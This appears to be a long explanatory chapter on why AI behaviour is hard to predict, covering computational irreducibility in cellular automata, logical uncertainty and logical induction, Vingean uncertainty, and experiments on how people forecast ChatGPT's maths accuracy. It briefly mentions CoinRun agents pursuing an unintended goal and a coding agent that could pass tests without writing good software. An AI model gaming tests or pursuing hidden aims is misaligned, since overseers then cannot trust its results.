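Researchers have more reason to publish a strange failure than an expected success, so the experiments described here probably exaggerate how often distribution shift causes trouble. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), models fine-tuned on some social science studies kept much of their advantage on studies they had never seen. The best model's predicted distribution of answers was 0.151 away from the real one on the paper's scale, where about 0.125 was the best achievable.

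Side effects of training are also often small. Hunter and colleagues found that training toward one trait typically moved the others about a quarter as much as the targeted trait. In the test by Chen and colleagues, a forecaster who always predicted no meaningful increase in a fault would have been right 78% of the time. Expecting little change is therefore a sensible starting point, but a forecaster who was certain of it, and gave every increase a probability of zero, would have had a Brier score of 0.22, worse than the 0.17 for someone who always said 22%.

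## Computational irreducibility and the limits of shortcuts

A formula can give a planet's position a thousand years from now without anyone calculating its position on each day before then. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems allow no such shortcut. He started from the fact that a computer is itself a physical system. A computer can find the result of its own computation only by carrying it out, so any physical system that can act as a computer should be just as hard to shortcut. Wolfram called this property computational irreducibility and thought it was common in nature.

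Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) makes a longer case for computational irreducibility. To predict a system in general, a forecaster has to "outrun" it, which takes more sophisticated computations than the system performs. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence states that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, people and their computers have no advantage over the things they want to predict. The principle is a conjecture, and most of the evidence for it comes from computer experiments with very simple programs.

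### Two simple rules

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a fixed rule for producing the next row. The simplest kind looks only at a cell and its two immediate neighbours, which allows 256 different rules. In Rule 30, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell takes the colour of the left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. In Rule 90, the new cell is black if exactly one of the two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rules give these rows:

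| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

Under Rule 30, the middle cell of row 3 depends on the middle cell of row 2 and its two neighbours. That middle cell and its right neighbour are both 0, so the new cell takes the value of the left neighbour, which is 1. One place to the right, the cell in row 2 is 0 but its right neighbour is 1, so the new cell takes the opposite value of the left neighbour. The left neighbour is 0, so the new cell is also 1.

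Rule 90 has a shortcut because it produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. The cell in row *n* that is *d* places to the right of the centre is white if *n* + *d* is odd. If *n* + *d* is even, let *k* = (*n* + *d*)/2. The cell is black if *n*, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere that *k* does. For the cell in row 100 that is 36 places to the right, *k* is 68. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 68 is 1000100, so the cell is black. Comparing these seven digits replaces the roughly 10,000 cell updates needed to run the rule to row 100.

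Nobody knows a method like this for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in total for answers to three questions about its centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 in the table). One is whether computing the *n*th cell takes work at least proportional to *n*. Wolfram had tried without success to predict the column with neural networks and to find patterns in it with many statistical tests.

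The rules are fairly similar. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, middle and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0, Rule 30 makes the new cell black when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is odd. Without the *qr* term it would be Rule 150, which also has a quick formula. Multiplying cells, as *qr* does, makes a rule nonlinear, but nonlinear rules can still have shortcuts. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a formula for Rule 22, which is also nonlinear. In even-numbered rows, the number of black cells is 2 to the power of the number of 1s in half the row number, written in binary. Row 100 has 8 black cells because 50 is 110010 in binary, which has three 1s.

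Small shortcuts exist even for Rule 30. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) build a table that gives the result of several steps at once. This cuts the time to reach row *n* from about *n*² to about *n*²/log *n*, but it uses a great deal of memory. They estimate that a table covering 27 steps would take up 4.5 petabytes, and that a program using it would have to run for about 60 years to overtake an ordinary well-written one. Wolfram had allowed for this trick on Wolfram Science, his book's website, but pointed out that a rule that does several steps at once is also more complicated. Irreducibility therefore has to mean that no *large* saving is possible, and defining it precisely requires specifying what counts as large.

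### What is proved and what is conjectured

The informal definition also counts some programs as shortcuts when they aren't. Suppose a program calculates the mirror image of each row of Rule 30 and flips the last one back. It never produces the actual rows along the way, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) deals with this by allowing for programs that follow nearly the same path as the system.

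A system is computationally irreducible if every program that gives its correct state for every step *n* is an approximate simulation. A program is an approximate simulation if it produces a piece of data for each step, in order, from which a second program can recover the system's actual state in much less time than the most efficient step-by-step simulation spends on an average step. If that simulation takes time *T*(*n*) to reach step *n*, its average time per step is *T*(*n*)/*n*, and "much less" means that the ratio of the recovery time to *T*(*n*)/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows.

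Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can compute the states of such a system faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that gives the right state for every *n* must be an approximate simulation. Adding the recovery of the actual state at each of the *n* steps turns it into a full simulation, which must take about *T*(*n*) or longer. The recovery takes much less than *T*(*n*) in total, so the original program must take about *T*(*n*) or longer too. The proof is for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Natal and Al-saadi assume a machine that can reach any address in its memory in one step, so their speed-up doesn't show that Rule 30 fails the definition.

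Whether any particular system meets the definition is an open problem. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the calculation of the *n*th prime number as candidates. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that if the first row has at least one black cell but only finitely many, no column ever settles on a single colour. The centre column could still fall into a longer repeating cycle, which would provide an easy shortcut. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) offers a quick way to evaluate a cell once someone has built a suitable description of the pattern, but it does not establish a minimum amount of computation for finding a centre cell.

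More is known about universal systems, which can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that no machine can always predict a universal system faster than the system runs, because the system can emulate that machine, which would then have to run faster than itself. Zwirn and Delahaye give a rigorous version, in which no method can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about (log *n*)² across all the programs it might run.

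Rule 110 is universal, and for that reason Israeli and Goldenfeld call it proven irreducible in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Zwirn and Delahaye still consider its irreducibility unproven. They seem right if the question is about one starting state, such as a single black cell. As Wolfram acknowledges, universality shows only that suitable starting states exist. It doesn't show how long it takes to work out what follows from any particular one.

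### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

Irreducibility, which concerns how much work a prediction takes, is different from undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to every property of what programs compute, apart from properties that all programs have or none have. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print "yes".

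The colour of a Rule 30 cell after a million steps is decidable, because anyone can find it by running the rule for a million steps. Undecidability arises when Wolfram asks about the final outcome, such as whether an automaton's pattern will ever die out. A pattern that hasn't died out after a million steps may still do so later.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility in arguing that people cannot fully predict advanced AI. But a language model with a maximum answer length always stops, so a developer who fixes the random choices and the rounding can find out whether its answer to a prompt contains "yes" by generating the answer. Even a question about all prompts up to a given length is decidable in principle, because there are finitely many of them. In practice there are too many to check. A vocabulary of 100,000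 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. If a program's last step deletes the word "yes" from everything it is about to print, we know the word won't appear, however complicated the rest of the program is. The theorem matters more for an agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory, and for anyone who hopes to build a checker that works on all software.

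A chaotic system, such as the weather, magnifies small differences in its starting state, so forecasts go wrong because nobody can measure that state exactly. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) treats chaos and the incompleteness of formal proof as independent limits on intelligent systems. Irreducibility is a separate limit that would remain even if the forecaster had perfect information. For example, anyone predicting Rule 30 already knows its exact starting state. The rounding differences that changed Feynman's birthplace from Queens to New York City are more like chaos, because a tiny difference in the numbers changed the text.

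Rule 30 is deterministic, so everyone who runs it from a single black cell gets the same centre column, even though that column looks random. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, well within the range expected from a billion coin flips, and Wolfram's company used the rule for years to generate random numbers for its software. When a language model picks tokens at random, by contrast, even a perfect forecaster can give only probabilities.

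### The argument that nobody can predict AI

Applied to AI, the argument from irreducibility goes like this:

1. An AI system performs an irreducible computation.
2. To predict the system, a forecaster needs a shortcut that takes much less computation.
3. An irreducible computation has no such shortcut.
4. So nobody can predict what an AI system will do without running it.

The third step is true by definition, but the first two are doubtful.

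Nobody has shown that any AI system is irreducible, or even that Rule 30 is. It isn't clear that the idea applies to a single token. To produce one, a standard language model passes the text through a fixed series of layers once, and the amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the question of a fastest method is only interesting for an endless series of results, because the fastest program for any one result just prints it. For example, Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, so anyone can look up cell 500,000,000 without running the rule. A single pass may still involve far more arithmetic than a person can do, which leaves the person logically uncertain about the output whether or not a shortcut exists.

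Long chains of reasoning are a better candidate for computational irreducibility. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, and each one depends on the tokens before it. An agent's next step can also depend on what it finds on a website or in a file, and its actions may change what it finds later. Suppose a user makes up a starting row and asks an agent to run Rule 30 on it for a million steps and report the middle cell. Judging by the speeds Wolfram reported in 2019, a desktop computer could do this in under a minute. As far as anyone knows, a forecaster without a computer could only guess.

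But that request is unusual; most people ask for things like a summary of a document. The agent's ability to run any program shows that some requests have answers that are very hard to predict. It is little evidence about typical requests, just as Rule 110's universality is little evidence about how it behaves from a typical starting state. A model may write thousands of tokens about an equation that the forecaster can solve in three lines. Training is also a long computation in which each step depends on the last, yet Chen and colleagues' structured forecaster predicted some of the effects of fine-tuning without doing any of it. Its predictions were far from perfect, but they show that a partial shortcut can exist.

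The second step in the argument, that prediction needs a shortcut, holds if the forecaster has to finish before the system does, starting at the same time on a similar computer. Forecasters usually don't face these constraints. For example, a developer can run a model today to predict what it will tell customers tomorrow. Wolfram accepts that one can always run a system and see what it does, so the disagreement is partly about whether this counts as prediction, as it surely does for anyone deciding whether to release a product.

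Running a copy has limits. Users often can't get an exact copy of the system, and nobody can run a system that hasn't been built yet. Because of random sampling, users also need many runs to learn how often each answer occurs. To predict an agent, the forecaster has to copy its surroundings too. A test version of a company's email system won't contain the message that a real customer sends next week, so the copy may receive different inputs from the original, which brings back the problem of distribution shift.

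### Predicting the outline without the details

A forecaster may not need the details of a system, even where those details are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this with cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, discarding the rest of the information. They then checked whether a new rule could govern the symbols. Simplifying the first row and then running the new rule must always give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying.

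Rule 146 produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and marked a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks turned out to follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Every stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block from each end at each step. If a row has nine black blocks side by side and no others, they shrink to seven, five, three, one and then none. Each of these steps takes three steps of Rule 146, so a forecaster can know that the last black block will be gone after 15 steps of Rule 146 without working out what the other cells do.

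Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, but some of the simplified versions aren't much use. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so one simplified version just marks where that sequence appears in the first row and predicts that it will vanish. They found no simplified version of Rule 30 and didn't know whether this was because of limited computing power or something deeper.

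*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. For example, the motion of the molecules in a room is very complicated, but a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air. This is a good reply to the claim that complex systems are unpredictable in every respect, but it is less helpful when someone needs to know where one molecule will be.

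The same is true of AI. The completions about Feynman differed in wording, but all said he was born in New York, so a user who only wanted his birthplace would have had no trouble. But a program that requires an exact string could fail because of the difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

### Agents smarter than the forecaster

Yampolskiy also gives a proof that doesn't depend on irreducibility. It concerns a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

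The proof shows at most that a person can't predict *every* decision the system makes. They may still predict some, just as a chess beginner can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict the decisions could have come up with them unaided. But someone who runs a copy of the system gets its decisions in advance without being any smarter.

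Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This rule is doubtful for tasks with one right answer. A model becomes easier to predict as it gets better at arithmetic, because the forecaster can work out the right answer instead of guessing which mistake the model will make.

The paper accepts that people can predict statistics and outcomes. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would play, but they knew it would try to win. Some writers on AI safety call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program gets smarter, forecasters become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result, but they can predict the result only if they know what the program is aiming for. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agents in training and thought they were trying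 to reach the coin would have predicted the wrong result, even though the agents were very good at getting through the levels.

### Which errors irreducibility could explain

A forecaster with no shortcut can still be well calibrated. Suppose someone has to predict cells in Rule 30's centre column, well beyond the part that anyone has calculated, and says 50% for each. If the two colours stay about equally common, this forecaster is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Nothing about the column is random, so the whole 0.25 is misprediction, and if Rule 30 is irreducible, only a computation about as long as running the rule could remove it. A forecaster who gives black a 90% chance every time scores

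0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

Irreducibility doesn't explain the extra 0.16, because it takes no computation to say 50% instead of 90%.

Irreducibility could explain why people can't tell which of several plausible things a system will do, perhaps including which route an agent will take through a long task. But irreducibility is a poor explanation for errors that mostly go in one direction, such as expecting models to count a rabbit's ears as well as people do. It also can't explain errors that a simple rule would have prevented.

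The evidence for irreducibility comes from mathematics and from computer experiments on simple systems. Wolfram did not measure how accurately people predict an AI system, and neither did Zwirn and Delahaye or Israeli and Goldenfeld. Yampolskiy relies on a proof and on examples such as Deep Blue.

Researchers could test for the effect in AI by giving a model puzzles that take 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, where each step depends on the last, and asking forecasters to predict its answers with a limited amount of computation. If the answers are irreducible, even the best forecasters should do no better than guessing from how often each answer occurs, until they can use nearly as much computation as the model. But language models use so much computation that an ordinary program might well predict many of the answers with a tiny fraction of it. In that case, people's errors on those puzzles would need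 another explanation.

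## Logical uncertainty about a system whose workings are known

A forecaster can have every fact that determines a language model's answer and still not know what the answer will be. Suppose a developer has the model's weights and the prompt, sets the temperature to zero and uses arithmetic routines that don't depend on server load. Only one answer is now possible, but the developer may still put the chance that it contains the word "yes" at 60%. The 60% reflects the developer's uncertainty about the result of a computation they haven't done, not randomness in the system.

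The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts logical uncertainty with empirical uncertainty. No amount of thinking will reveal a computer's output if it depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, but thinking is enough, given enough time, if the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

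### Why standard probability theory can't describe this

Probability theory has good rules for learning from observations, but it leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*:

P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*).

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. The rules of probability require people to be at least as sure of a statement as they are of anything that implies it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that anyone who follows this rule must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, then by the same argument they must be just as sure that it isn't. In both cases, the rule prevents them from assigning a 10% probability to the digit being a 7.

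The developer has the same problem. Let *F* be all the facts about the model, its settings and the prompt, and let *Y* be the claim that the answer contains "yes". *F* implies either that *Y* is true or that it is false. If the developer is certain of *F*, the probability of *Y* has to be 1 or 0, so assigning it 60% breaks the rules of probability. These rules assume that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

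In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, to comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and finding the digit would cost $50 in computer time. A sensible person might pay up to $1 for the ticket, but according to the theory, it is worth either $10 or nothing, and the bettor should already know which.

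In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed solving the problem by tying the rules to what a person knows. People have to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is true, and the rule about *A* and *B* applies only once they know that *A* implies *B*. This also answers the usual argument for the strict rules, that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose money. A bookmaker who also doesn't know the digit can't do this, because they can't tell which side of the bet to take.

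Hacking's proposal allows the developer to say 60%. But it also allows a bettor who knows nothing about a digit to be 99% sure it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules this way leaves open what probability a claim should have before anyone has proved or refuted it.

### Logical induction

Their own answer, logical induction, sets a standard for how a reasoner's probabilities should change over time. Each day the reasoner gives probabilities to precise mathematical sentences, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7", while a slow and reliable procedure proves one sentence after another. A good reasoner should give high probabilities to many true sentences long before the procedure proves them.

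The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a 75% probability has to buy or sell shares at 75 cents. The traders it deals with are computer programs. On day *n*, a trader can base its orders on all the prices so far, but the time it takes to compute its strategy can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

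Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. They calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every combination of true and false sentences that the proofs so far haven't ruled out.

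The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls this a "partial solution" and adds that the exact meaning of "efficient" isn't crucial.

A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices, which prevents a paradox. Suppose a sentence is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at or above that price. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

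Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, with limits on how much each can lose, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader makes almost no money.

### What the criterion guarantees

A reasoner who meets the criterion can learn a pattern well before anyone could check it. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves the claim for one input, but this might take a day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. On day *n*, the reasoner has to price the sentence "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2". If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect a dollar and start again. The trader would make at least five cents each time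 and never risk more than a dollar. Under the criterion, no efficient trader can do this forever, so the price must eventually stay at or above 95 cents. The same argument works for 99 cents.

This doesn't show which of the three numbers the program will output. But the prices of the three possibilities must eventually add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each.

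If no efficient method can pick out places in the digits of π where 7s are more common than elsewhere, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Savage's bettor can reasonably pay $1 for the $10 ticket, and now has a reason not to pay much more.

The prices are also well calibrated in the long run. Of the sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80% are true, provided that this share converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. They arrange sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after four groups, the last 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same answer, so at least 90% of the total are true or at least 90% are false. A forecaster who said 50% every time would look badly calibrated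 without having made a mistake. People who forecast the general pace of AI progress have a similar problem, since many of their predictions succeed or fail together.

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above a given level. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and cannot choose which questions to work on, so it doesn't help a developer who needs to know by this afternoon whether an answer will contain "yes".

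The theory is more useful for deciding which errors a lack of computing power can excuse. Someone who can't calculate a remote digit of π can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of 10%. But suppose a forecaster has seen many results in which irrelevant passages made models less accurate, and still expects such passages to do no harm. A very simple trader could make money by betting against this forecaster, so avoiding the error wouldn't take much computation.

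### Logical uncertainty without irreducibility, and the reverse

Logical uncertainty depends on what a particular forecaster has worked out so far, while irreducibility is a property of the process itself. For example, a program might start with 1, multiply by 7 a thousand times and print the last digit of the result. Most people who read this description don't know what the program prints, even though they have all the facts. But the last digits repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and a thousand steps complete the cycle exactly 250 times, so it prints 1. The process therefore has an easy shortcut, but forecasters remain uncertain about the output until they notice it.

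Irreducibility can also occur without logical uncertainty, when someone has already done the computation. Anyone who has looked up a cell in the published part of Rule 30's centre column knows its colour, even if there is no quick way to calculate it. If the rule is irreducible, a cell far beyond the published part involves both irreducibility and logical uncertainty.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

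People can be very unsure of each step in a process and still be confident about how it will end, which is called Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The spectator can predict either player's next move only by looking for the best one they can find, so they would make the same prediction for both in any given position. Yet they expect Kasparov to win, and this prediction can be tested because he might lose.

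*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explores the idea with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, you are well calibrated, although you have shown no knowledge of chess. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your prediction for the next move is the same whichever program is playing, but you should expect RandomBlue to play much worse.

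Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 1% to losing moves because you can't see what is wrong with them. Deep Blue's search detects their flaws, so it avoids them. RandomBlue has a 1% chance of playing one each turn, so its chance of playing at least one over 40 turns is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

If RandomBlue plays a move that you thought was bad, the move probably is bad, but if Deep Blue plays it, you probably missed something.

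The contrast between the programs depends on your logical uncertainty. With unlimited time to calculate, you would know Deep Blue's move in every position and give it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then make the same moves as Deep Blue.

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who writes a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help. This doesn't apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

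### When confidence in the outcome is justified

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you expect to arrive on time. This is reasonable because you believe your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If any of these were false, you would have much less reason to expect to arrive on time.

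A commenter on the essay thought it unremarkable that people can predict a system's result without predicting its actions. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, people can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. Likewise, Kasparov's record is reason enough to expect him to win, even for someone with no idea how he chooses his moves. On this view, we can recognise a system that pursues a result because the result stays the same while the actions vary.

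This is useful for predicting AI systems, because users often have a record of what a system has achieved but don't know what it is aiming for. But several aims can fit the same record, as they did with the CoinRun agents.

The same caution applies to a coding agent that has made a company's software pass its tests hundreds of times. The company can be fairly confident that the agent will pass the next set of similar tests, even though nobody there could predict the code it will write. The company has much less reason to be confident that the software will work in situations the tests don't cover. To find out, it would have to try cases where the agent could pass the tests without writing good software.

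### Is it just a lack of facts?

Most users don't have a model's weights and don't know its system prompt, so some of their errors come from ordinary ignorance rather than logical uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can search the web, for example, is missing a fact that thinking harder won't supply. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that in practice people usually face both kinds of uncertainty at once.

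But giving users the missing facts wouldn't help them much if they couldn't also do the computation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, has about eight billion weights. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 16 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 500 years to produce that token.

Users don't always need the weights either. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, someone who expects the model to be right can improve their prediction by doing the multiplication, without learning anything new about the model.

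### An experiment to isolate it

The basic test for logical uncertainty is to give people more time to think but no new facts. This would be practical with a tiny neural network. A network with 100 weights needs about 200 arithmetic operations for each input, which a person with a calculator could do in about an hour. The experimenter should choose inputs on which the network often gives wrong answers, since otherwise people could predict its answers by solving the problem themselves.

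Half the participants would receive all the weights, and the other half would receive a copy with several important weights blacked out. Within each half, the experimenter would randomly give some people two minutes and others an hour, then ask everyone for probabilities. Extra time might improve anyone's Brier score a little, for example by letting them reread the instructions. But if it helped people with all the weights much more than people with missing weights, that would be good evidence that logical uncertainty had caused part of the error in the two-minute forecasts.

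Adding groups with 15 or 30 minutes would help separate logical uncertainty from irreducibility. If scores improved steadily with more time, people would probably be finding partial shortcuts. If scores hardly improved until people had time for nearly all 200 operations, that would suggest there were no shortcuts they could find.

An experiment on a full-sized open model could vary forecasters' computer time instead of their thinking time. Skilled forecasters would receive the weights, the prompt and enough computing power for 1%, 10% or 50% of a full run. The results would show how much of their error comes from not having done the computation, which we can't learn from the theorems about ideal reasoners.

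## Judging what is hard for an AI by what is hard for people

A teacher who sees a student get 7 × 8 wrong will doubt that the student can do algebra. The teacher would learn much less from a mistake on a calculus problem, because many good students make those too. Dreyfuss and Raux call this way of judging people the ability model. They call it human projection when people judge an AI the same way, assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI.

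### The ability model

The ability model gives each person one level of ability in a subject and each task one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, a strong student's chance of success becomes a larger multiple of a weak student's, while their chances of failure differ most in proportion on easy tasks.

Suppose a strong student passes 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student passes 80% and 15%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy question (20% against 2%) but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (85% against 40%). The strong student is four times as likely to pass a hard question but hardly more likely to pass an easy one. If a teacher starts out thinking that a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a single answer should change the teacher's beliefs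 as follows:

| What the student does | Chance that the student is strong | Predicted success on another hard question |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| No answer yet | 50% | 38% |
| Passes an easy question | 55% | 40% |
| Passes a hard question | 80% | 51% |
| Fails a hard question | 32% | 29% |
| Fails an easy question | 9% | 19% |

To apply this to an AI, a forecaster needs to know which tasks are difficult for the AI, and few people do. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix in what they know about humans:

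perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty,

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. At 1, a forecaster treats human difficulty as the AI's difficulty. Such a forecaster would react to a miscounted rabbit's ear as the teacher does to a wrong answer to 7 × 8.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test, ranging from fourth-grade to high-school level. They defined each question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They also asked the August 2023 version of ChatGPT each question once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on the questions people found hardest as on those they found easiest.

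Another 911 adults estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each question correctly, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. Participants solved each question themselves before giving their estimate, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

For every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty, people lowered their predicted chance of a correct answer by an average of about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The actual drop was 10 points for a person, because of how the experimenters defined difficulty, and close to zero for ChatGPT. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, but it got about 80% right throughout. ChatGPT answered only 414 questions, once each, so its accuracy might have declined slightly with difficulty, but probably not as steeply as people predicted.

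Participants' average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but they were poor at predicting which questions it would get right. When they gave ChatGPT a 10-point better chance on one question than on another, it was only 0.6 points more likely to be right. When they made predictions about people, the same 10-point gap corresponded to a 5.8-point difference.

The average misprediction is small when measured by the Brier score. If ChatGPT has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, a forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.16 on average. Saying 90% on an easy question adds (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and saying 65% on a hard one adds about 0.02. Many individual predictions were worse than these averages suggest. For example, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, and each of those adds 0.04.

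These predictions don't prove that people think of ChatGPT as human-like, since someone could expect any machine to make more mistakes on longer problems. Solving each question first may also have made people think about its difficulty more than they would in ordinary use. The gentler slope for ChatGPT also doesn't show that people relied less on difficulty when judging it. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people lowered their predictions by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The gentler slope may therefore come partly from a belief that machines are good at mathematics.

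In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted whether ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and then revised their prediction. As the ability model implies, a success raised predictions more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. But failing an easy question lowered predictions by only about 5 points more than failing a hard one, although the two kinds of question differed by 68 points in difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

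### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing use

Suppose a company knows how well its staff do on easy and hard tasks, and finds that an AI does better than they do on the hard ones. Under the ability model, the company concludes that the AI has more ability than its staff and must be better at the easy tasks too, so it uses the AI for both. If the AI does worse on the hard tasks, the company concludes that it has less ability and uses it for neither. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully (*λ* = 1), using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice, even when it would be the most profitable.

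Not using the AI is always stable, because a company that never tries it sees no results that could change its mind. Using it for everything can also be stable, even if the AI is worse than the staff at easy tasks. The company explains all the results with a single estimate of the AI's ability, so good results on hard tasks can outweigh bad ones on easy tasks.

In an experiment based on this theory, participants assigned 60 mathematics questions, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and after each one saw whether the answer was right. People got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which would give an average of 14.4 correct answers (7.8 + 6.6). Choosing the AI for everything would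 give 13.2.

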